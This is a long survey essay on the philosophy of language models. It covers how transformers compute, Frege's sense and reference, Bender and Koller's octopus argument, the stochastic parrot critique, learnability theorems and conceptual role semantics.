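# Whether language models have meaning and represent the world: conceptual role accounts and the stochastic parrot critique

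## Language models and the kinds of meaning in dispute

A large language model is a computer program that computes which pieces of text are likely to come next in a given text. By repeating that step, it produces answers, essays and computer code. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether its sentences mean anything, and about whether anything inside the program stands for the things those sentences seem to be about. Critics hold that a system trained on words alone can learn how words go together but not what they are about, and some have called such a system a "stochastic parrot". Some defenders reply that meaning lies largely in how concepts relate to one another, and that text contains plenty of evidence about those relations. Others reply that words get their reference from their history of human use and keep it when a machine repeats them.

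### How a language model works

The program first splits its input into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. The splits depend mostly on how often strings of letters occur, not on where the meaningful parts of a word begin and end. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of "metaphysics", which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, processes as "met", "aph" and "ysics".

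Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, which is a long list of numbers. At first this vector is the same wherever the token appears, so "bat" gets the same numbers whether the text is about cricket or caves. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention computes, for every token, a weighted mix of information from the tokens up to that point and uses it to revise that token's vector. The weights depend on the text. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention can add information from "class" to the vector for "it". After a few layers, the vector for a word reflects its context. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) notes that "play" ends up with one vector in "the children play" and another in "theatrical play".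 These revised vectors are the model's internal states, or activations, where researchers look for representations.

From the final vector the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The program picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the whole computation again. The probability of a complete text is then a product of these steps:

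P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

The model's internal numbers, its weights, start out random and are learned rather than written by hand. During pretraining, the program computes probabilities for the next token in a real passage, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. The usual measure of error is −log p(actual next token), which is close to zero when the model gave that token a probability near 1 and large when it gave it a probability near 0. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens to produce a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

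A language model's training objective describes what shaped the system but not everything the system came to do, and finding out what else it can do takes experiments on the trained model. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding that a system trained to predict tokens only predicts tokens and so cannot mean or understand anything. The same reasoning would imply that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a set of hammers hitting strings. Pointing out the fallacy gives no positive reason to think that a model does understand.

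### What today's models have been through

After training a base model to predict text, developers train it further on sample conversations. Then they have people rank several responses to the same prompt, train a second network to predict the rankings, and adjust the language model so that its responses score higher with that second network. For tasks with results that a computer can check, such as a calculation or code that has to pass a test, they can reward correct results without a human judge. Millière and Buckner report in the 2026 survey that the most advanced models are now also trained to write out a "reasoning trace" before answering. Many models also train on images, which the program converts into vectors and processes together with the vectors for text. The meaning of "LLM" has broadened accordingly, and van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language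 Models*, use it for systems that handle images, code and commands to other software as well as language.

The leading models of late 2026 have generally had all of this training. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published perhaps the most influential argument that language models do not understand language. Their argument was about a system that learns only from text, which still describes a base model trained on text but not a current chatbot. Anyone extending the argument to the chatbot has to show that the rankings, the checked answers and the pictures make no difference.

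Researchers disagree about how human feedback affects a language model's internal states. Schüle thinks it steers the output but leaves the internal representation of language much as it was. By contrast, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that feedback favouring factual accuracy can give internal states the function of tracking the world, which text prediction alone may not.

### Form, content and reference

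Form is the observable side of language, such as ink marks, sounds or tokens. Content is what an expression is about or what it states. The two vary independently. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiß" have the same content in different forms, while "bat" is one form with at least two contents, a flying mammal and a piece of sports equipment.

Reference, the relation between an expression and the thing in the world it picks out, is narrower than content. The German logician Gottlob Frege showed in 1892 why it cannot be all there is to meaning. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to the planet Venus. If reference were the whole of meaning, "the morning star is the evening star" would be as uninformative as "the morning star is the morning star", yet it can tell someone something new. Frege explained that the two names have different senses. A sense is a way of presenting the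 object, here as a bright body in the morning sky or in the evening sky. He compared this to looking at the moon through a telescope. The moon is the object referred to, the image inside the telescope is the sense, which different observers can share, and the image on each observer's retina is that person's private impression.

An expression can also have a sense but no reference. Frege's example was "the least rapidly convergent series". The phrase is intelligible, but it refers to nothing, because for any convergent series there is another that converges more slowly.

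Language models learn from text, which contains a great deal about how things are presented. A large corpus records that the evening star appears after sunset, that it is bright, and that it turned out to be a planet, but it does not contain Venus itself. Someone could therefore suppose that a model acquires something like sense without reference. Frege gives that idea some support, since he held that anyone "sufficiently familiar with the language" can grasp a name's sense. But Schüle recounts that Michael Dummett later described sense as a means of determining reference, and that Gareth Evans argued that sense without any reference is impossible. On their readings, relations among words that never pick out an object would not amount to sense at all.

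### Original and derived meaning

Philosophers use the word "intentionality" for aboutness. In *Intentionality*, Dennett and Haugeland (1987) explain that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. Pictures, signposts and written words are also about things, but on the common view their aboutness seems to derive from the minds that produced them (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). For example, a person's thought that Shakespeare was born in 1564 is about Shakespeare without anyone having to interpret it, whereas a photocopy of that sentence is about him only because somebody once wrote the sentence with him in mind.

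Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, ask how far the comparison between language models and photocopiers applies. They call the meaning of an author's original inscription "basic" and that of a photocopy "derivative". A copy can have derivative meaning even if nobody oversees the copying. If a page falls out of a biography of a poet and into a malfunctioning copier, the copy still refers to the poet, because the right causal chain connects it to the original.

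An obvious objection is that language models write sentences nobody has written before, so there is no original to copy. Lederman and Mahowald use two toy programs to argue that a sentence can be new and still have only derived meaning. The first picks single words at random from human text. Each word may refer, but if the output happens to read "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that the string as a whole means nothing, because the words came together by chance. The second takes a human sentence and swaps the name, printing "Barack Obama was born in 1564". That sentence is new and false, but it is meaningful, because the program reliably carries over the grammatical structure of its source along with the words.

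The distinction between basic and derived meaning allows for an often overlooked position, that a language model has no mind but its output is still meaningful. The distinction does not show that a model could have only derived meaning. Lederman and Mahowald stipulate that only things with beliefs, desires and intentions produce basic meaning, so whether a model produces any depends on whether it has those states, which the distinction cannot settle.

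### Three questions about one sentence

Arguments about "whether language models understand" tend to run together three questions:

1. Does the model's output mean anything?
2. Do the model's internal states represent anything?
3. Does the system understand or believe anything?

The word "bat" has two standing meanings in English, and something has to settle which one is in play on a given occasion. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) say it is the speaker's intention. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat in the window, mistakes it for the animal and says their example sentence, "A bat is stuck in the window". Everybody else can see that it is a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect that most people would judge what she said to be false, even though her listeners would naturally hear her as talking about the cricket bat. If that is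 right, her intention fixed the content of her words, despite her listeners' more natural reading. They also argue that even the standing meanings of words depend on speakers' attitudes, that a language model has no attitudes of the right kind, and that its output therefore has no literal meaning.

Suppose a user types "I heard squeaking upstairs and went to look", and a language model continues with the bat sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say the output means nothing. Someone who accepts derived meaning can say it means that a flying mammal is stuck, provided the model's use of "bat" here connects in the right way to people's use of the word for the animal. That connection needs to be explained, because the training text contains plenty of uses of "bat" in both senses.

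The vector for "bat" might or might not represent the animal, whatever we conclude about the output. A researcher could test this by checking whether the vector differs systematically between animal and sporting contexts, and whether changing it changes what the model writes next, say from "its wings" to "its handle". Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the model cannot tell the two senses apart internally, because "bat" receives the same vector either way. This is true only of the token's initial vector, since attention uses the context to revise it in later layers. But they also hold that any set of vectors is open to many interpretations, and this more general worry still applies. A difference between two vectors does not by itself make one about mammals and the other about sports equipment.

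Belief requires more than representation. A belief has to represent something as true and guide what the system infers and does. A system that is continuing a story could have a state that represents a flying mammal and influences its next words, without believing anything the story says about a window.

These questions can also have different answers for people and office machines. A photocopier that reproduces the bat sentence from a letter produces meaningful words, but it has no beliefs and no internal state that represents bats. Or suppose Sita overhears the sentence without learning which kind of bat the speaker meant, and later reports, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." The earlier speaker's intention fixes what Sita's words mean, but she plausibly does not fully understand what she has reported.

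Lederman and Mahowald complain that the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen often switch, without saying so, between asking whether an agent refers and asking whether particular written words do. An agent may need beliefs and desires to refer, but a photocopier, which has neither, seems to produce words that refer.

### How researchers have divided

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, some months before ChatGPT came out. It asked whether some generative model trained only on text, with enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Of the 327 respondents who had recently published in the field, 51% of those who took a side agreed.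 Respondents had guessed, on average, that 49% would. Agreement rose to 67% for a model that also had images or other sensory data.

The survey is now dated, and its even split was never very reliable. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined, so respondents may have been answering any of several questions. Agreement was 61% in the United States and 31% in Europe, and Americans made up 58% of the sample but only 35% of the membership of the field's main professional association. In a more representative sample, agreement might well have been below half.

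Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, surveyed 303 researchers in several fields between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 36% marked language understanding as something that current systems lack, which Højer and colleagues read as a change since 2022. The comparison is shaky because the 2022 question was about what some text-only model could do in principle, while the later one was about existing chatbots. Leaving an item unmarked is also weak evidence that a respondent thinks current systems have it, since 47% did not mark embodiment as lacking even though ChatGPT has no body. In the same survey, only 29% agreed that current systems are intelligent, with agreement at about 56% among students and about 23% among senior researchers. The survey is nearly two years old, and new models have appeared since.

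More recent writing sorts people by attitude rather than counting them. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) distinguishes "anthropomorphisers", who apply words like "understanding" to language models without apology, from "deflationists", who want to talk only of statistics and matrix multiplication. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) falls between them. It grants that there are good reasons for doubt but traces many of the most sweeping denials to misconceptions about human cognition and about AI. There are also "indifferentists", who think the question doesn't matter as long as the output is useful. Their position suits someone who wants a working translation much better than someone who wants to know whether a model's words, or its vectors, are evidence of what it believes.

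## The argument that text alone cannot teach meaning

Bender and Koller's argument has two well-known ancestors. In both, a person is surrounded by Chinese writing and cannot read any of it.

### The Chinese room and the Chinese dictionary

By the late 1970s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, some AI researchers claimed that computers already understood some natural language. The philosopher John Searle replied with a thought experiment in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). Searle imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching incoming characters with outgoing ones by shape. If the rules are good enough, people outside will take the replies for a native speaker's, but Searle still won't understand any Chinese. A computer following the same rules has nothing that Searle lacks, so he concludes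 that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding. A common reply is that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the system as a whole might understand Chinese.

Ten years later the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them, and not only to the people who read them. Suppose someone has to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more characters to look up. Harnad thinks this would be difficult for someone who already speaks another language, though codebreakers and decipherers of ancient scripts have done something like it by drawing on their first language and their knowledge of the world. He thinks it would be impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language from the dictionary alone.

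Harnad's remedy is to connect a basic stock of words to perception, enough for the learner to learn other words from descriptions. The learner needs detectors that reliably pick out categories such as horses and stripes from sensory input. Once those categories have names, a learner who has never seen a zebra can find out what one is from the description "a horse with stripes".

Harnad was writing about systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He thought that neural networks were not such systems, and proposed them as a likely mechanism for connecting names to things. A language model is a neural network, so if the dictionary problem arises for it, the cause is what the model learns from rather than how it computes.

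### Bender and Koller's definitions

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, were responding to researchers and journalists who wrote that models such as Google's BERT "understand" language. By form they mean the observable side of language, and they define meaning as a relation between form and something else:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents. M contains every pair (e, i) in which people can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. Understanding means recovering i from e. Bender and Koller say that intents are always about something outside language, but they interpret "outside" broadly. The intent behind "Open the window!" is about a window, while other intents are about bank accounts, computer file systems or a world the speaker has made up.

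They add a relation for what stays constant about an expression across all its uses, which they call its conventional or standing meaning:

C ⊆ E × S

Here S is the set of standing meanings. Bender and Koller do not choose a theory of what standing meanings are, but they require each one to have an interpretation, such as a way of testing whether a sentence is true in a model of the world. Millière and Buckner trace the contrast between standing meaning and what a speaker means to the tradition of the philosopher Paul Grice.

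In conversation, the two relations work together. A speaker with an intent i picks an expression whose standing meaning s suits i. The listener recovers s, then works out i from the situation and from guesses about the speaker's state of mind. Bender and Koller borrow an example from the psychologist Herbert Clark, in which a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon". No dictionary gives the required sense, so the listener has to infer that the photographer wants a hand tucked inside the coat.

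With these definitions, their argument runs as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language.
2. A language model learns only by predicting strings, so its training data contain only form.
3. Form alone does not carry enough information for a learner to work out M or C.
4. Therefore a language model cannot learn meaning, however much text it trains on.

They also predict that a system trained only on form will fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", because it cannot connect what it says to the world. Searle, by contrast, grants that the room replies perfectly but still denies that it understands.

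### An octopus, a pile of code and a box of photographs

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen either island. But it is very good at statistics, and it eventually learns to predict how B will answer A. O then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

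O succeeds at small talk, which is mainly social and only requires replies that fit what came before. Next, A invents a coconut catapult and sends B instructions for building one. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refer to and cannot build the catapult. But O has noticed that B often said "Cool idea, great job!" when A wrote about ropes and nails, so O sends that. A may well be satisfied, and Bender and Koller say this is because A does all the work of finding meaning in the reply. Finally, a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. O has nothing useful to offer, and would fail the test here if A lived long enough to notice.

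The octopus story tests inventiveness under pressure as well as knowledge of what words mean, and many fluent English speakers could not help with the bear either. Bender and Koller therefore add two narrower cases. In one, developers train a language model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. The model never sees a program run. The testers then ask it to execute a program and give the output. A program's meaning here is the function from its inputs to its outputs, so the complications raised by the Napoleon example do not arise. In the other case, a model learns from English text and a large collection of photographs, but nothing links the text to the photographs. The testers show it a picture and ask how many dogs are jumping.

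Bender and Koller agree that these tests are ridiculous and unfair. They use the tests to point out what the training data lack. The data in the Java test don't record what programs do, and the data in the photograph test don't link words to pictures.

They also appeal to how children learn. Dutch children who watched German television did not pick up German, and English-learning infants learned to tell Mandarin speech sounds apart from a live speaker but not from recordings. This evidence does not fit the argument very well. Television supplies pictures along with speech, so the children who failed to learn German had more than form. Telling speech sounds apart is a matter of form, and language models easily learn the form of text from passive exposure. The studies show that children need interaction, but a machine might learn differently.

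### Does the definition assume the conclusion?

In the essay *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, Gyges objects that the argument assumes its conclusion. If meaning by definition involves something outside language, and the training data consist of language, then a model cannot learn meaning, and no experiment could show otherwise. Gyges adds that the conclusion does not follow on theories where patterns of use or roles in inference make up at least part of meaning.

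The second complaint is fair. Bender and Koller's reply is that a definition that left out the world would ignore what people use language for, which is to communicate their intents. But that only explains why they prefer their definition. Whether words need a speaker's intentions to mean anything is a large, separate question.

The charge of circularity is less convincing. Defining meaning as a relation to something outside language does not by itself make that relation unlearnable from language, because learners often infer things that their data do not contain. Julian Michael's *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020) gives the example of a hidden Markov model, a statistical model in which a sequence of unseen states produces the observations. A learner can sometimes recover the pattern of hidden states from the observations alone, provided it assumes from the start that a process of this kind produced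 them. So the argument depends on the claim that form carries too little information. That claim is not true by definition, and it needs support that the octopus story does not supply.

Gyges also points out that much of language is about language. A lawyer interpreting a statute is writing about a text, and most people learn what habeas corpus is through language rather than direct experience. This weakens the picture of a strict division between words and the physical objects they refer to. But a law student who learns "habeas corpus" from a book already knows what prisons and judges are, so they are in the position of Harnad's second-language learner. The example doesn't show whether someone could learn every word this way.

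### Whether text contains only form

Programmers write unit tests, short pieces of code that check whether other code works. A test might assert that a function returns 9 when given 3. The Java code on GitHub contains many of these tests, and therefore many examples of inputs paired with outputs. Bender and Koller concede that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these, but only if a human developer had equipped it to identify and interpret unit tests. In that case, they say, the learner has "partial grounding in addition to the form".

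The developer may not have to do anything. Suppose a model is predicting what follows "assertEquals(f(x),". Programmers rarely leave failing tests in their code, so the best prediction is usually the value of f(x). Michael observes that working out what the function returns is then just one of the problems involved in predicting the next token. Code also contains less obvious clues. Programmers almost always look up items in a list by a number within the list's length, which is evidence about the values those numbers have when the program runs. Other researchers have since looked for this kind of information inside models trained on programs.

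Ordinary prose has something similar, though weaker. People tend to say what they believe, and what they believe is often true, so true sentences are over-represented in a large body of text. This bias toward truth is far from perfect. Michael notes that people mention black sheep more often than their numbers warrant, because white sheep are not worth remarking on, and that "pigs fly" may well be a more common phrase than "pigs walk".

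Bender and Koller also limit their argument by conceding that if form comes with "grounding data of some kind", a system could learn meaning to the extent that the data represent communicative intent. They exempt systems trained on tasks such as reading comprehension. Gyges argues that, by this standard, the images, checked answers and human ratings used in current training provide at least partial grounding. This does not settle how much meaning a system could learn from them. A rating, for example, records that a person liked an answer, but little about what the person took it to mean.

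### How much a learner needs besides text

In Michael's extension of the story, the octopus, O, has learned from the cable where every colour word lies on three scales, from light to dark, from warm to cool and from saturated to washed out, but does not know what any of those six words mean. Eventually O follows the cable ashore and asks A to demonstrate them. O can then apply "lavender" correctly, although nobody has ever shown O anything lavender. Michael asks where O learned the word, and the only answer Michael can accept is "partly underwater, and partly on land".

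Bender came some way towards this in an online discussion at the conference where the paper appeared. Bender wrote that there is a lot of information in the patterns of language, and that with a "toe hold" somewhere a learner could in principle get a long way. If so, the dispute is about how large the toehold has to be. Michael thinks it could be quite small, and might even consist of general assumptions built into the learner, which every learning system has in some form. The original thesis would survive because the learner would still need some toehold, but only as the weaker claim that text alone cannot teach some part of meaning. In their chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long report on large general-purpose models, Potts, Icard and colleagues looked for definitive reasons why such systems could never come to understand language. They found none,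 though they did not think it obvious that the systems would.

Researchers have built translation systems from separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated examples. Bender and Koller write that if such a system became as accurate as one trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They add that accurate translation might turn out not to require understanding. That is possible, but anyone who can drop a task from the list of things that need understanding as soon as a machine succeeds at it has no way of finding out that they were wrong. Today's chatbots do not settle the question, because the text they train on includes translations. Related work on translating between the internal vectors of different models is more directly relevant.

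### What assertions can teach

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) replaced the thought experiment about code with a theorem. It examined whether assertions, such as those in unit tests, give a learner enough information to work out what expressions mean.

They give each expression e a value in each context κ, written ⟦e | κ⟧, where the context is the text to the left and right of the expression. The learner can put questions to an oracle, an imaginary device that always answers correctly:

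ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise

In the language of simple sums, for example, the oracle will confirm that "2+2" and "4" have the same value. This is more help than any real text gives, and Merrill and colleagues intend it as an upper limit. The learner must use finitely many questions to compute a representation μ(e) of each expression. A second procedure, δ, which cannot consult the oracle, then has to tell from the representations alone whether two expressions match, in every context where both make sense:

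⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧ if and only if δ(μ(e), μ(e′) | κ) is true

If this is possible, Merrill and colleagues say that the learner can emulate the language's meanings.

A learner can always represent which expressions have the same value if each expression keeps one value wherever it can occur, a property called strong transparency. To represent an expression, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and uses the oracle to check whether each one has the same value as the expression. When it finds a match, it represents the expression by the number of that string in the list. Two expressions get the same number exactly when they have the same value. The search always ends because the list includes the expression itself.

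The method stops working when an expression's value can change with context, as with variables in code and pronouns in English. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of small programs that vary in two numbers: n, which is written in the program, and m, which is hidden. Each program contains a function, leq(), that returns True if n is less than m. The family includes a case where m is infinite, so leq() always returns True.

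Suppose that m is infinite. The learner tests whether leq() and True have the same value for various n, and they always do. It must eventually stop, having tested nothing higher than, say, n = 1,000. If m had been 1,001, every test would have given the same result, and the learner would have produced the same representations. But the two languages differ at n = 1,001, where leq() is False in one and True in the other, so the representations must be wrong for at least one of them. The same argument applies to any stopping point, so no learner can emulate the whole family.

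Merrill and colleagues conclude that assertions do not give an ungrounded system enough to emulate meaning in general, and they expect natural language to be harder still. However, they prove nothing about natural language, and they list several ways in which their standard is strict, including that it allows no mistakes and covers contexts of every length. If n has a maximum, the learner can find m by repeatedly halving the range, which takes only about log n questions.

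A more serious problem with using the theorem against language models is that grounding would not obviously help. A learner who could run the programs and watch the results would also have seen only finitely many cases, and could not tell 1,001 from infinity either. People face the same difficulty when they draw conclusions about all cases from some of them. The positive result is also limited. A learner that groups "2+6" with "8" has correctly sorted the expressions by value, but the procedure gives it no way to know that the value is eight. Merrill and colleagues accept that an ungrounded system lacks meaning if meaning is a matter of picking out objects in the world. They ask only whether such a system could emulate it.

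### How the predictions have fared

Bender and Koller tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. It replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" A longer prompt, in which a survivalist gives advice, did no better. One completion recommended punching the bear and running to the store, and another suggested strapping the sticks to one's chest. They also prompted it with "Three plus five equals". In five attempts, GPT-2 answered seven, six, ten and five, and once produced a story with no number. Bender and Koller wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

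That prediction failed within the year. GPT-3, the next model in the series, also learned only by predicting text. According to Michael, the blogger Gwern Branwen gave it several of the same prompts, and it got the arithmetic right. With some coaxing, it also produced reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. Questions about building a catapult are no longer hard for chatbots. Gyges cites an early version of GPT-4 that worked out how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. It suggested placing the eggs on the book in a three-by-three grid.

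Bender replies that the octopus story was meant to show what is missing from a language model's input, not to serve as a test. It claimed only that some test would eventually expose the lack. Michael accepts this reading and adds that GPT-3's bear advice may have been partly reproduced from national park leaflets, which is different from coping with a new situation. But Bender and Koller treated GPT-2's bad answers as evidence for their view when they wrote that its bear advice was useless because it did not know what the sentences meant. Good answers must then be at least weak evidence against that view.

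The bad answers were weak evidence in any case, because GPT-2's task was to continue web pages, and a page that begins with a man, a bear and some sticks is more likely to be a comic story than a safety notice. A model could know a lot about bears and still write the comic story. Michael describes this as testing a model "out-of-task", and the same objection applies to GPT-2's arithmetic.

A high score can also be misleading evidence of understanding. Bender and Koller cite experiments in which BERT did surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments, but fell to chance when researchers added altered questions so that telltale words no longer gave away the answers. Michael recalls a 2015 panel on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of questions designed to require common sense. Someone asked Leora Morgenstern, who had helped propose it, what it would mean if a purely statistical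 system passed. She answered that in that case it was "not the test we thought it was". BERT's results show that this reaction can be right, but Michael warns that a sceptic who always reacted this way could ignore all possible evidence.

Language models have since undermined another of Bender and Koller's reasons for expecting O to fail. They argue that because people constantly have new things to say, O could keep up the pretence only by memorising infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This assumes that a system that hasn't learned meaning can only look replies up. A trained model has a fixed number of weights and answers messages nobody has sent before, so it must be doing something more general than lookup, whether or not that counts as "understanding".

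### The stochastic parrot

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave the critique its name. Most of the paper is about other problems, including large models' energy use, the prejudices in internet text and the difficulty of documenting so much data. The case against understanding takes up only a few paragraphs and relies largely on Bender and Koller. Both papers define a language model as a system trained to predict strings.

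The passage that introduces the parrot tries to explain why people find meaning in machine-written text. Human speakers share common ground, intend to convey something and keep track of each other's states of mind. Readers bring the same habits to any text in a language they know, and build a partial picture of whoever wrote it. Bender and colleagues argue that a language model's text is not grounded in communicative intent, in "any model of the world" or in any model of the reader's state of mind. They add that if one side of the exchange has no meaning, the other side's sense of having understood something is an illusion. They conclude that a language model is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities "but without any reference to meaning".

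The reason Bender and colleagues give is much narrower than their claim. They write that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, and that the machine has no ability to do so. That might be a reason to deny that the model has communicative intent, but it has no bearing on whether the language model contains a model of the world. That depends on what training produced inside the network, which researchers can investigate. "Stitching together" also suggests that the system joins phrases from a stored stock. Models do sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, as they mention, but a system that picks one token at a time need not copy any phrase.

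A reader's understanding can be real even if whatever produced the text had no intent. A photocopier has no intent, yet someone can learn from a photocopy when Shakespeare was born. An example from Bender and colleagues shows the difficulty with calling such understanding an illusion. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, as "attack them" in Hebrew. Bender and colleagues note that the man had an intent and the software lost it. But the output was dangerous because the Hebrew words meant "attack them".

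A footnote suggests a different test for communicative intent, which is whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of the system's output. This is a sensible question to ask about a chatbot, but accountability depends on laws and contracts, and a company could accept it without changing the model's weights. If accepting it would give the model's words communicative intent, then intent is not something a system learns or fails to learn from its data.

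The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) goes through the passage line by line and defends most of it. He argues that a model reflects how people talk about the world rather than the state of the world itself. He thinks looking up a train in a live timetable makes the model more useful but changes little, since the train's position reaches the model as more text. He finds the remark about the reader's state of mind the hardest to accept, because companies use human ratings to fit the text to an imagined reader. He also concedes that the internet is full of people sharing thoughts with listeners, but he thinks the training data preserve the form of that sharing and lose the intent.

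Two of the paper's four authors published clarifications in 2026. In March, Margaret Mitchell, who had signed the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", wrote that "stochastic parrot" applies to the language models inside AI systems, not to the systems as a whole. "Parroting" meant producing likely continuations from what the models have learned, not word-for-word playback. Mitchell also defended the phrase as a guard against assuming that human-sounding text comes from a human-like mechanism. In May, Bender wrote that "stochastic parrot" was a description, not a hypothesis. Bender also allowed that models trained on images and text may meet the definition of understanding in a thin way, presumably because pictures connect words to something outside language.

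These clarifications are substantial concessions. *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), an article in the online magazine The Argument, points out that "stochastic parrot" described systems that only predicted the next token, and says that today's models are nothing like them. Even Salvaggio, in *on flocks*, has moved away from using the parrot metaphor to describe systems of several cooperating agents. Gyges adds that critics who apply the phrase to current chatbots go beyond the premises meant to support it.

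Calling the phrase a description also invites the objection that nothing could count against it, which Gyges already makes against Bender and Koller's definition. The objection holds for part of the description. If "without any reference to meaning" only restates how a system was trained, together with a definition of meaning under which such training cannot teach it, then no performance by the system could show that part to be false. But the claim that the text draws on no model of the world would be false if researchers found such a model inside the network and it shaped the network's output.

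The phrase "stochastic parrot" cannot predict how well a language model will perform if no performance could refute it, though people often use it to make such predictions. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, a student newspaper's report of a lecture at Harvey Mudd College, quotes Bender as saying that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and comparing the model to a Magic 8 Ball. Taken literally, this is testable and false, because language models, unlike a Magic 8 Ball, can get better at arithmetic with training. Bender may have meant that predicting text does not aim at truth. That is a better point, but it does not apply to a model that developers have also rewarded for answers that a computer verified as correct.

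## Conceptual role semantics: meaning as a concept's part in thought

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and something outside language. Another philosophical tradition starts from how people use an expression, especially what they infer with it. Conceptual role semantics is the theory that a thought or word gets its content from the part it plays in a thinker's reasoning and, on some versions, in perception and action. Philosophers developed it as an account of human minds, decades before language models existed.

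One source of the theory is Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that "the meaning of a word is its use in the language". This is too broad, because hammers and "um" have uses but don't mean anything. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, Wilfrid Sellars was arguably the first to put inference at the centre of the theory. Sellars also allowed for moves into language, as when someone sees a tomato and thinks "that's red", and moves out of it, as when someone decides to stop and then stops. Moves into language are not enough to give anyone a concept. A thermostat responds reliably to cold but has no concept of cold. A person with the concept of red also knows that red things are coloured and that something red all over is not blue.

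### What the theory is meant to explain

Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, separates two projects that are both called "semantics". One is to work out, for example, how the meaning of "John hopes angels exist" depends on the meaning of "angels exist". The other is to explain what it is about a person that gives their words and thoughts meaning. Conceptual role semantics belongs to the second project, so it isn't meant to list what individual words mean.

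Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, argues that "cat" is meaningful and "glurg" is not because "cat" has a suitable causal role in people's thinking. This would be circular if describing the role required mentioning meanings, so he gives an example of a role that an engineer could check without knowing what any of the symbols meant. Suppose a thinker has the sentence "Felix is a cat → Felix is an animal" in some internal code. The arrow means "if … then" if the sentence interacts with others in the right ways. It tends to produce "Felix is an animal" when combined with "Felix is a cat", and "Felix is not a cat" when combined with "Felix is not an animal". The question "Is Felix an animal?" also tends to start a search for "Felix is a cat".

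A thought's conceptual role includes only some of its effects. Block compares this to the way herring have many effects on the world, only some of which matter to cooks. Happy thoughts may be good for the immune system, and one person may reason more slowly than another, but neither fact bears on the content of the thoughts.

The theory also gives a reason to accept the systems reply to Searle's Chinese room, a dispute that otherwise rests on conflicting intuitions. If the Chinese symbols have the same roles in the whole system as they have in a Chinese speaker's head, then on Block's view the system understands Chinese, even if the man inside doesn't. This does not follow if the man merely works out what a Chinese speaker would say. A modern physicist can work out what Aristotle would have concluded about motion, but can't think like someone who has never distinguished average from instantaneous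 velocity.

### "And", force and genes

The theory works best for logical words. Gilbert Harman's account of "and", which appears in the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, comes down to two rules:

- Introduction: from P and Q, infer "P and Q".
- Elimination: from "P and Q", infer P, and likewise infer Q.

David Chalmers gives the same rules in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style* and traces the approach back to Rudolf Carnap in the 1930s. A symbol that works this way in someone's reasoning means "and", whatever it looks or sounds like. The rules also determine when the combined sentence is true, provided they never lead from truth to falsehood. The introduction rule makes "P and Q" true whenever P and Q are both true, and the elimination rule makes it true only then. Together they give the complete truth table for "and" without anyone having to point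 at anything in the world.

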